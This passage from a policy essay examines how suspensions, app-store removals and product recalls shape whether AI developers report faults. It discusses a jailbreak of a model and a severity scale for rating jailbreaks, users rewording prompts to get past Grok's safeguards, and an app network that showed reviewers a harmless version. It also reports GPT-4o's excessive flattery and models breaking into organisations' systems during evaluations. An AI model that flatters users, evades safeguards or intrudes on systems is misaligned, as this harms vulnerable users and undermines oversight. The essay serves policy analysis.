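| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try | Simple to prompt, but needed manual work afterwards |
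| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find | Arguable: private at first, but easy to find |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak level 0, however easy or well known it is.

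The capability gain therefore matters most, and it depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before anyone else had found it would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible for a single bug but less reassuring for general abilities, because one poorly guarded model anywhere could lower the rating of similar jailbreaks for everyone else.

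On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would be a level 0. Officials who believed that it unlocked a cyberweapon would have put it near the top. With a shared scale, both sides could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but someone they both trusted would still have had to test the other models. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do this. They would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one, try it on models across the industry and match the government's response to the risk. CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's but include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long autonomous tasks.

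In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, modelled on the scale security teams use for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a standard way to assess such risks nor proportionate remedies for them. An agreed scale would also help with this problem.

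### What the case did to the incentive to report

Amazon told the government about the jailbreak two days after Fable's release. Outsiders can evidently find weaknesses in a popular model quickly, so the probability of detecting a jailbreak of this kind is high. But Amazon is an imperfect example of a rival that tests a product to get it blocked, because it had a large stake in Anthropic's success and sold access to its models. Its reasons for going to the White House remain unclear.

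The condition for reporting also depends on what a report costs the developer, and the June order probably raised that cost. Developers hear about minor jailbreaks all the time, and they now know that one of them can lead to a product's worldwide suspension. For Wren's maker, even a 2 percent chance that a minor report leads to an 18-day suspension would cost an average of $7.2 million per report. Such a developer might sensibly tell the government only about jailbreaks that it expects others to find.

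Anthropic's request for an outside opinion may also have counted against the company. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", might have inflamed tensions and helped bring on the controls. If so, the next company to receive a worrying report has a reason to show it to fewer people, and fewer experts will be able to correct a mistake.

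The suspension gave independent researchers mixed incentives. Those who want a fault taken seriously have seen that a call to the White House can achieve more in a day than a report to the developer. But reporting a fault could also take the model away from all defenders, which gives researchers who rely on it for defensive work a reason not to report. Outside testing also stopped during the shutdown. 0DIN's researchers had to stop when Fable went offline, and 0DIN expected them to find more jailbreaks once it returned.

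No one appears to have published figures that show which of these effects was stronger. When Fable came back, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks. It has not released a count of submissions, and even a large count would be weak evidence about the suspension, because the new programme itself made reporting easier. There is also no evidence that rival companies now report each other's faults more or less often. Anthropic did disclose incidents of its own on 30 July, a month after the controls ended. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations, though Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

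## What happens when app stores remove a product?

Regulators have suspended only a handful of chatbots, but Apple and Google often remove apps from their stores. When they removed AI apps, developers responded in two ways. Several fixed the forbidden function after a complaint if it was a side effect of something else, while some whose whole business depended on it hid it from reviewers and kept releasing new apps. Outsiders found most of the faults, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a developer would report a fault that only it knew about.

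### How a removal works

Apple and Google check an app before they offer it in their stores. Lin (2021), in *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store*, reports that Apple's reviewers finish half of their checks within 24 hours and over 90 percent within 48. If a store learns of a fault later, it can warn the developer, remove the app or close the developer's account. Under Google's rules, a removed app can return once the developer submits a version that complies, while a suspension normally ends the app's listing permanently and counts as a strike against the developer's account. Developers can appeal to both stores. In the EU, the Digital Services Act also requires the stores to give reasons for their decisions and to accept complaints for at least six months.

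When Apple removes an app for breaking its rules, the developer has to fix every problem and go through review again. Most removals are therefore corrective suspensions, at least formally. The time allowed for fixes seems to depend on the case, and some developers can make them while the app stays on sale.

Removal from an app store cuts off less of a product than most government orders do. If Apple removed Wren's phone app, new customers could not download it, but Wren's website and the products other businesses had built on its model would still work. People who already had the app would probably keep it. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found that removed apps kept working on the group's test phones.

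### Apps that undress people

"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. Google's and Apple's app stores both prohibit them. Google's rules explicitly ban apps that claim to undress people, while Apple long relied on a general ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, ran three tests in 2026 of how well the stores enforced these rules, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. The first two reports were *Broken Promises* and *Dangerous by Design*.

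| Report | Where the testers looked | Apps that could undress women | Removals that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Top results for words such as "nudify", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 in Apple's store, 55 in Google's (38 in both) | Apple 28 by its own count, 27 by the watchdog's; Google 31 |
| April 2026 | Top ten results for seven search terms | 18 of 46 in Apple's store, 20 of 49 in Google's | Apple 15, Google 7 |
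| October 2026 | First 15 results for 14 terms, on four accounts set up for a 13-year-old | 135 across both stores | Some, by both stores |

The rising totals do not prove that the problem grew, because the October search used twice as many terms and went further down the results. By the watchdog's figures, the January apps had 705 million downloads in total, but many were general photo editors or face-swapping tools, and plenty of their users presumably never made nude images of anyone. There is better evidence that the apps' safeguards are weak. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper from Cornell and Georgetown whose researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They could make nonconsensual nude images in 109 of them, and another 16 refused only some of the attempts.

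Some developers fixed their apps. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company whose dress-up app had produced a nude picture, told the watchdog that "the app should not behave in this way." It released a stricter Android version the same day and asked for more time on the iPhone version. Apple put two of the apps it had removed in January back on sale after their developers revised them, according to Particle.news' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*.

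For its April report, the watchdog retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, which had all produced nudity in January. They no longer did so, but all three would still put a woman in a bikini, which the watchdog considers a breach of Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people. It is unclear whether a removal, a warning or the bad publicity prompted the developers to make the change. Google does not always seem to read the rule as strictly as the watchdog does. A lawyer for Reface, another app on the January list, said that Google had investigated it and found it fully compliant, although it still offered bikini templates.

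Authorities have begun to put pressure on the stores. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters concerning 13 nudification apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Apple removed three and began closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). On 2 December, the day the EU's ban on such apps took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The ban applies to the apps' developers, many of them small and outside Europe. The Commission questioned the stores under the Digital Services Act, and the stores are much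 easier to locate and fine than the developers.

### The requests to remove Grok and DeepSeek

On 9 January 2026, the day before the first national block on Grok, three Democratic US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026) quotes their demand that the apps stay out "until X's policy violations are addressed". Neither store removed either app, and to outsiders it looked as if Apple had done nothing.

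Apple had threatened xAI privately. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter from Apple to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April. Apple had examined updated versions of X and Grok and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" (quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes*, 2026) but Grok had not. Apple rejected the Grok update, warned that it could remove the app, and approved a later version after xAI made more changes.

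Apple reviewed xAI's first fix and rejected it. In this respect it was stricter than Indonesia, which let Grok return after receiving a written commitment. But Apple kept its warning private, so other developers could not learn from it what Apple would tolerate, and the threat could hardly have deterred anyone except xAI.

Grok did improve between January and April. Around the end of January, most of Reuters' prompts for sexualised images still worked, but in April the Tech Transparency Project reported that the Grok app refused to undress women in uploaded photographs on both iPhone and Android. However, the two tests used different prompts, and Asma's *Apple warned xAI to fix Grok deepfakes or risk App Store removal* mentions reports that some users could still get past the safeguards by rewording their requests. Apple also cannot take all the credit, because regulators in several countries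 were investigating at the same time.

The fix did not reach every product that used the model. The watchdog found an app called Uncensored AI in Apple's store. A developer in Tokyo had built it on Grok through an API, which lets one company's software use another's model. The app produced a topless picture from an ordinary photograph. The developer said he had "no idea" that Grok could do this. He tightened the settings, gave the app a blander name and raised its age rating to 18. A store that reviews apps one at a time can approve the model developer's own app while other apps built on the same model still have the fault.

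In May 2025 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek either to remove its apps from the German app stores or to meet the legal conditions for sending personal data to China. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to review the notice and decide for themselves whether to remove the apps. Regulators in Italy and South Korea had already acted directly against DeepSeek.

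The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices make Apple and Google judges of complicated privacy disputes, and that a non-binding notice could make an app "illegal" in one country while it remains fine in the next. The objection is a good one, because a store's reviewer can see whether a picture shows a naked woman but can't see whether Chinese law adequately protects a German user's data. A developer whose app is removed over that question also has no court ruling to appeal.

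### Do removed apps come back, and do they change?

Two large studies, both from before the current wave of AI apps, tracked apps that disappeared from the stores. Lin compared daily snapshots of Apple's entire store from January 2019 to April 2020 and found that 1,033,488 apps disappeared at least once. About 35 percent of them returned, 57 percent of those within ten days. Lin concludes that most developers fix the problem and relaunch quickly.

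The data don't fully support that conclusion. Lin could not tell which apps Apple had removed and which the developers had withdrawn themselves. A developer that withdraws an app can put it back unchanged without a new review. The study also did not compare how the apps behaved before and after. Many of the missing apps had probably just been abandoned, since 85 percent had no user ratings and about two-thirds had not been updated in over a year.

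Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Why are Android Apps Removed From Google Play?*, collected 1.5 million apps from Google's store in early 2015 and looked for them again in September 2017. More than half were gone. For 4,236 of these, about half a percent, the same developer was offering an app of the same name under a new package name, the store's identifier for an app. Wang and colleagues treated these as routine changes by developers such as Opera, which makes a web browser. The method cannot detect a banned developer that opens a new account and renames its app, because the two apps then look unrelated, so neither study shows how many apps returned this way.

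Both found that a few developers account for a large share of the missing apps. In Google's store, 1 percent of the affected developers had released more than 20 percent of the missing apps, and in Apple's, 5 percent had released over 46 percent. For a developer that releases dozens of apps, losing one is a routine business expense. A developer account costs $99 a year with Apple and a one-time $25 with Google. WonderSnap, one of the apps in the January report, had earned about $50,000, enough to pay for many new accounts.

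### Hiding a function from the reviewers

Lin also examined 854 apps that had ranked in the top ten of their categories shortly before they disappeared. The researchers used user reviews, descriptions and search keywords to infer a likely reason for 722 of the disappearances. In 405 cases, the description did not match what the app did. One app that claimed to forecast the weather was actually for gambling, and it had nearly 120,000 user ratings by the time it disappeared. These reasons are the researchers' inferences, not Apple's, but such a false description is hard to explain except as a way to get the app past Apple's reviewers.

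AI developers have since used a more elaborate method. In November 2026 the magazine WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that investigators traced the network to a company in Hong Kong. *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one of the apps, Viefur, which sold portraits of pets. After each download, the app sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and where the user had come from. The server then selected either the innocent version or one that made sexual images of real people. Users could apparently get the explicit version by, for example, clicking on a Facebook or Instagram advertisement before downloading, so a reviewer who had not come through the advertisement might see only the pet portraits.

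Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). WIRED found that the network had sometimes published dozens in a week, so the removals may have undone less than a week of its work.

Apple had tightened its rules against hidden features a little over two weeks earlier, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, points out that Apple said the old rules already prohibited such apps, and argues that its review process cannot stop a developer from switching functions after approval. Tsai is right that new wording will not help with an app that shows reviewers something different from what customers see. Secret checks after release might catch such an app if the testers behaved like ordinary customers and reached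 it through its advertisements.

The stores also depend on developers to describe their apps honestly when they set age ratings. The October report found that nudify apps were often rated as suitable for minors. Those developers would have lost younger customers by rating their apps honestly, and a false rating seldom had consequences for them until an outsider tested the app. Kaplow and Shavell would predict that self-reporting fails when, as in this small example, detection is unlikely and people lose by telling the truth.

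### Large developers, small developers and the stores' own interests

Apple removed 28 little-known apps within days of the January report but negotiated with xAI in private. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes an old suspicion that app stores treat rich and popular companies more leniently. The contrast is real but less stark than it looks, because Apple also warned some of the smaller developers first. Removing X would also have affected many people who use it to read the news.

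The stores earn money from the apps they are supposed to police, taking up to 30 percent of payments made inside an app. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two companies' combined share was at most $35 million, which is trivial for either of them. The 135 apps in the October report had earned $3.9 billion, which gives a share of up to $1.2 billion, although much of that must have come from harmless uses. Apple and Google also sold advertisements for nudify apps in their own search results. This does not prove that either company spares apps for the sake of the commission. Carelessness would produce the same record, because a store saves money by waiting for journalists to find violations instead of searching for them itself.

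### How much of this applies to a large AI developer?

Wren's maker could not start again with a new account under another name, as the Hong Kong network did, because that would not replace its one well-known product, its contracts with business customers or its model, which was very expensive to train. A suspension therefore threatens it far more than a removal threatens a maker of disposable apps. It also has less reason to resist a repair, because undressing people is a small part of what Wren does. The company can give that up and keep its business, as Collart's developer could.

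Developers of suspended AI models will probably make narrow repairs, as developers of removed apps do. Collart stopped producing nudes but went on producing bikinis, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable was likewise built around the one technique that Amazon had reported. A developer that wants its product back has an incentive to fix only what the complaint describes, so the authority has to test for related faults as well.

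A large developer could, in principle, use the same server trick. Because its model runs on its own computers, it could show an inspector one version and the public another, or loosen a safeguard after the inspection. But many employees would have to take part in the deception or fail to notice it, and any of them could reveal it. Not reporting a fault found in an internal test is much easier. The app stores offer almost no evidence about that kind of failure to report, because anyone with a phone and a photograph could have discovered what these apps did.

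## Do product recalls make later products safer?

American car makers have had to notify owners of dangerous defects since 1966, and researchers have used the records to check whether a company's later cars improved. No comparable record exists for suspended AI models. The car studies suggest that large recalls lead to slightly fewer injuries, and that companies learn more from recalls they start themselves than from those a regulator forces on them. Both findings have other plausible explanations, because a recall depends on whether somebody admits a fault as well as on whether one exists. An AI developer can carry out a recall far faster than a car maker, but is less likely to know what caused the fault or what else the repair will change.

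### How a car recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars and must recall them if a safety defect emerges. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), they must report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The report must describe the defect, state how many vehicles may have it and list the warranty claims, field reports and other events behind the decision. The manufacturer must then write to the owners within 60 days and offer a free repair. Nobody may sell a new car with an open recall, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), so a recall includes a corrective suspension of unsold stock.

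The five days start when the manufacturer decides there is a defect, not when it receives the first complaint, so a hesitant company has a reason to keep investigating. American courts do not accept a company's refusal to reach a conclusion as an excuse, but NHTSA still has to show what the company knew and when.

NHTSA can also decide itself that a defect exists. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires it to tell the manufacturer as soon as it makes an initial decision, and the manufacturer can then present its case against that decision. If NHTSA still finds a defect, it can order a recall, which the manufacturer may challenge in court.

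Most recalls never get that far, and many begin without any pressure from the agency. NHTSA (2026) separates recalls that it "influenced", for example by opening an investigation, from those it did not. In 2025 it influenced 123 of 997 recalls, but those 123 covered half of all the recalled vehicles and equipment. Since 2005 the average influenced recall has been five times as large as the average uninfluenced one. One possible explanation is that manufacturers resist hardest when a recall is expensive. Another is that NHTSA may be more likely to notice a fault in a million cars than a fault in ten thousand, because it produces more complaints.

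### Early-warning reports

The TREAD Act of 2000 gave NHTSA a way to learn of possible defects before a manufacturer admits to them. Congress passed it after a scandal over Firestone tyres, which Ford had been replacing on its cars abroad before the American recall. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) describes the resulting duties. Manufacturers tell the agency how many consumer complaints, warranty claims and property-damage claims they receive, and send it reports from the field. They also report recalls they carry out in other countries, and every month they send copies of what they have told dealers and owners about defects. If someone claims that a defect caused a death, the manufacturer must report the claim within 60 days of the end of the quarter.

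These duties apply whatever the company thinks of its own product. A car maker must count a complaint even if it considers the complaint baseless, and doing so does not admit a defect. A company also gains less from choosing not to investigate, because the agency receives the raw numbers either way. The reports take a modest amount of time. NHTSA estimates that 273 manufacturers together spend about 51,000 hours a year on them, an average of 188 hours each.

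The system still relies on companies to submit reports. Eric Hein, who had petitioned NHTSA to investigate lorry trailers without side guards, told the agency that one trailer maker was missing from its database. NHTSA confirmed that the company had failed to submit data for several quarters. Hein also named eight fatal crashes that he thought manufacturers should have reported. NHTSA found that only one probably met the criteria for reporting, and that five of the trailers were too old for the rules to cover. A regulator that relies on such reports has to check for missing ones, and it can overlook faults that appear late in a product's life.

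The TREAD Act also introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for people who deliberately mislead NHTSA about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone. It added a safe harbour for those who did not know their conduct would lead to such harm and who correct the record within a reasonable time. Angelucci and Han noted that leniency schemes rarely protect individuals in this way.

### How a medical-device recall works

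Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them. If they correct or remove a device because it threatens health, they must report that within ten working days of starting. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes a recall as a voluntary action by companies carrying out their responsibility to protect the public.

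The FDA can compel a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Recall Authority*, the agency first gives the company a chance to consult, then orders it to stop distributing the device and notify users. After offering the company a hearing, the FDA can then order a recall. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has used this power only four times since 1990 because the process takes so long. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 3,934 devices that companies recalled in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all voluntarily.

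A "voluntary" recall can mean that a company acted before anyone asked, or that it gave in before the regulator issued an order. For cars, NHTSA's figures at least separate the recalls that the agency influenced. The FDA has used its power to order device recalls four times in 35 years, so that power probably doesn't frighten many manufacturers. Lawsuits, hospitals that stop buying, and the FDA's other powers, such as inspections and seizures, probably put more pressure on them.

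### Do car makers learn from recalls?

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, asked whether a company learns more from a recall it chooses or from one the regulator imposes. A forced recall may push a complacent company to search thoroughly for the cause, or it may make managers defensive, so that they do only what the order requires. Haunschild and Rhee used every recall between 1966 and 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States, and estimated how a company's past recalls of each kind affected its later recall rate. Voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. The researchers attributed this at least partly to shallower learning after a forced recall, and found that the effect differed between companies that made many kinds of car and those that specialized.

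The result depends on counting later forced recalls. A car maker can reduce that count by building better cars or by recalling faulty ones before NHTSA insists. A company that starts recalling faulty cars earlier would seem to have learned a great deal on this measure, even if its cars had as many faults as before. Owners would benefit from getting repairs sooner, but the company wouldn't be building safer cars.

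Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, came closer to measuring safety. They followed 27 makes of car, with about 95 percent of US sales, from 1995 to 2011. For each year they divided the number of cars a make recalled by its sales in the previous year. They looked at the reliability of the make's new cars one year later, and at its recalls and the injuries that they could attribute to faults in its vehicles two years later. They compared changes within each make to rule out lasting differences between makes such as Lexus and Pontiac.

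Larger recalls were followed by slightly fewer injuries and recalls. For a car make of average reputation, recalling an extra four years' worth of sales was associated with about 4 fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of 70, and about 0.25 fewer recalls, compared with an average of 7. But the average make recalled only 0.88 years' worth of sales annually. On the same estimates, a recall of that size would reduce injuries by about 1 percent.

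Some of that reduction must come from repairing the recalled cars. Better evidence that manufacturers learn from recalls is that new cars, including models that were not recalled, also became more reliable. After the very large recall described above, owners reported about 0.5 fewer problems per hundred new cars in the first 90 days. By the published estimates, this improvement accounts for about a fifth of the fall in injuries. Owners' reports also include rattles and awkward switches, so they measure general quality better than safety.

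The improvement was greatest among brands with poor reputations, and Kalaignanam and colleagues found no detectable improvement among brands with the best reputations. They suggest that a good reputation protects a company from blame and so weakens its motive to change. The best brands may also have had less left to improve. Companies whose car models shared more parts, platforms and factories improved more, presumably because they could apply lessons from one model to the others.

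None of this evidence comes from experiments. After a scandal, a company may hire new managers, face lawsuits and attract NHTSA's attention all at once, and each of those could make its cars safer. Earlier findings on how experience affects later recalls are also mixed, according to *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food recalls.

### What a recall count measures

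NHTSA counted 645 recalls in 2005 and 997 in 2025, but this rise probably does not mean that cars became about 55% more dangerous. Cars now contain far more software and electronics, manufacturers collect more data, and NHTSA has the early-warning reports. More recalls can mean worse products, but they can also mean that companies detect more faults or are more willing to admit them.

A falling count is just as ambiguous. NHTSA influenced 288 recalls in 2008, 33 in 2022 and 123 in 2025. Changes in how hard the agency pushed more likely explain at least part of that swing than changes in safety do. Haunschild and Rhee used this count as a measure of safety for an earlier period. Applied to these years, it would imply that car makers improved almost ninefold in 14 years and then lost much of that gain in three.

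The number of recalls also depends on managers' choices. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage influenced how often companies voluntarily recalled seriously faulty products, but had no such effect on forced recalls. This difference would be hard to explain if recalls depended only on defects.

An authority that suspended AI models would have the same difficulty. If developers reported 40 incidents in the year before it gained that power and 20 in the year after, the threat of suspension might have made models safer, or it might have made developers less willing to report incidents. To tell which, the authority would need a measure that developers do not control, such as injuries, which the car study used, or the failure rate when outsiders run the same test on successive models.

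### What delays a recall

Car makers seem to delay recalls until another company has announced one. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years using a model of whether one event makes others more likely soon afterwards. They found that 73 percent of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained between seven and eight recalls after the first. The fall in share price was up to 67 percent larger for the company that went first than for those that followed, though the advantage of following faded over time.

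A manager who has found a defect therefore has a reason to wait until a competitor goes first. Clusters of recalls can also have innocent causes, so they don't prove that managers wait. Several car makers may buy the same faulty part, as many did with Takata's airbags, or one company's recall may prompt others to check their own cars. Similarly, in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic began checking its past tests for security incidents after OpenAI disclosed one.

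Knowing when each company first learned of its defect would help to show whether it was waiting to announce a known defect or checking for one. ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* reports that George Ball, one of the researchers, wants NHTSA to publish that date for every recall in a searchable form, as the FDA already does. Publishing the dates would cost little and would make long delays embarrassing for companies.

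Experience also seems to make recalls faster. *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* (Ni and Huang, 2018) found that companies with more past recalls recalled cars sooner after discovering a problem. Part of the delay may therefore come from inexperience in tracing faults, which a harsher penalty would do little to fix.

Philips's recall of breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea is a prominent example of delay. ProPublica reports that news organisations found the company had received thousands of additional complaints before the 2021 recall without notifying the FDA. According to GAO, the FDA received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines from 2021 onwards, though such reports do not establish that the machines caused the deaths. Neither the FDA's power to order recalls nor the company's duty to report led the company to disclose the complaints in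 time.

It is not clear that a stronger threat would have helped. When activists attack a company over safety, its managers may recall more products voluntarily, or they may suppress recalls for fear of looking incompetent and losing their jobs. In their review of the research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) consider the two reactions equally plausible and list this among the questions that still need study.

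### OpenAI's recall of a flattering model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them absurdly and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could harm people in a fragile state. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

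The rollback amounted to a recall, though no regulator had asked for it. It was very cheap for a suspension, because OpenAI could keep ChatGPT online with the older version and so kept its customers and revenue. A company in that position has little to gain from hiding a fault. OpenAI would also have had little chance of hiding this one, since users were posting examples widely online.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because results from the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release checked for flattery. It promised to add one that did, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to announce even small updates.

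There is some evidence that the next product was better. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released that August, gave flattering answers to fewer than 6 percent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the two models differed in too many ways to tell how much of the improvement came from the April episode. Still, the company now measured a fault that it had previously left to its testers' intuition, which is the sort of learning Kalaignanam and colleagues looked for in new cars. The 14.5 percent figure also suggests that the model restored by the rollback still flattered users, though less than the withdrawn version.

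### How far the comparison with AI holds

Speed is the clearest advantage of a software recall. An average of 65.8 percent of cars recalled between 2012 and 2022 were repaired, according to NHTSA. The rate was about 87 percent for cars up to three years old, but older cars change hands, and recall letters go to the wrong address. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. By contrast, OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, and users didn't have to do anything.

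From 2021 to 2025, carmakers used remote software updates for all or part of the repair in recalls covering about 21 million vehicles, or 14 percent of all vehicles recalled. The US recall system already covers some AI. Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox all recalled automated-driving systems between 2022 and 2025. These recalls may eventually provide better evidence than recalls of brakes or airbags about whether developers of learned systems improve after a recall, but there have been too few so far for statistics like those on cars.

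A developer can recall an AI model quickly, but this usually makes the fault harder for outsiders to study. After a car recall, an engineer can still remove and examine the faulty part. When a developer replaces a model on its own servers, outsiders normally lose access to the faulty version, so they cannot check the company's account of what went wrong or try the old prompts on both versions. An authority that wanted to verify a repair would have to make the developer keep the old version available for testing.

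The cause of a fault is also harder to find in an AI model than in a car. NHTSA expects a manufacturer to say where in the car the defect is, but OpenAI could not trace its model's fault to a single component. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that they may together have caused the fault. Retraining a model is also a less certain fix than replacing a weak ignition switch, because the developer knows only how the new version performs on the tests it has run, and the fault may survive in situations those tests leave out.

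Fixing one problem in a model can also make other things worse. Restoring the old GPT-4o meant giving up whatever the update had improved, and the filter added to bring Claude Fable 5 back in July 2026 also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Replacing a car's airbag does not usually affect the steering, but a language model uses the same weights for every answer, so a developer that changes them to fix one behavior has to retest many others.

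If Kalaignanam and colleagues are right that shared parts spread the lessons of a recall, a developer whose products all run on one model should benefit even more, because a repair to the model itself reaches every product. Adding a filter to one app leaves the others unchanged, as the case of Grok and Uncensored AI showed.

Finally, an AI developer's customers may push it to undo a fix, while car owners push for defects such as failing brakes to be fixed and stay fixed. Some people liked GPT-4o's flattery, and many users complained that GPT-5 was cold when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days and then made GPT-5 warmer, though it said its tests showed no increase in flattery.

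## Have firms hidden defects because they feared a shutdown?

Falsified records are stronger evidence of concealment than a slow recall, which may only mean that a car maker is still looking for the cause. Fear of a shutdown is much of the reason the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hid cracks in its reactors for over a decade. It may also have influenced what Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, left out of its account of a 2023 collision, although Cruise's managers seem to have worried at least as much about press coverage. At General Motors and the airbag maker Takata, cost, poor communication and fraud better explain the concealment. All four cases were eventually exposed, so they are poor evidence of how often firms conceal defects successfully.

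### Cracks in Tokyo Electric's reactors

In July 2000 a former engineer at a subsidiary of General Electric (GE) told the Japanese government that TEPCO, Japan's largest electric utility, had falsified inspection records and tried to hide a repair by editing videotapes. Officials telephoned TEPCO about the allegations on 4 July, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. They also leaked the whistleblower's name to the company, according to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002) by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group. The matter made little progress until May 2002, when GE told TEPCO of 24 more suspect cases. On 29 August the nuclear regulator published a total of 29 cases, at 13 of TEPCO's 17 reactors.

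TEPCO later judged its own conduct improper in 16 of these cases. Nine concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel and guides the cooling water. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* describes how staff left cracks out of the Japanese inspection reports, although the English versions often mentioned them. In 1993 they painted four repair clamps black so that nobody would notice them. When government inspectors followed up an anonymous tip in 1998, TEPCO had descriptions of cracks deleted from the records and hid the cracks with a metal plate.

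Japanese rules gave the staff a reason to hide even harmless cracks. The technical standard specified how to design and modify a reactor, but not how large a crack could safely become in one that had been running for years. Many Western countries had such limits, so an operator there could measure a crack, calculate how fast it would grow and keep the reactor running if the part would still be strong enough at the next inspection. In Japan the accepted response to a crack was to repair or replace the part, and a reactor earns nothing while it is under repair. Citizens' Nuclear Information Center quotes a former TEPCO vice-president who blamed the lack of a standard on public hostility to nuclear power. Neither the utilities nor the regulator had wanted to propose a rule that let cracked reactors run.

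TEPCO's choice of what to report fits this explanation. It replaced cracked bolts at three reactors and told the government about them, but it hid most of the cracks in shrouds, which take far longer to repair. It eventually replaced several of the cracked shrouds, and described some of this work as preventive. Hiding the cracks therefore let TEPCO choose when to stop a reactor, even where it still made the repair.

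If the rule encouraged concealment, other utilities should also have hidden cracks, and at least two did. *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that Tohoku Electric had never told regulators about pipe cracks that appeared in 1988, and that Chubu Electric had left eight cracks out of its reports on one reactor. This is better evidence about motive than anything in TEPCO's own records, because it makes the concealment hard to blame on one company's character.

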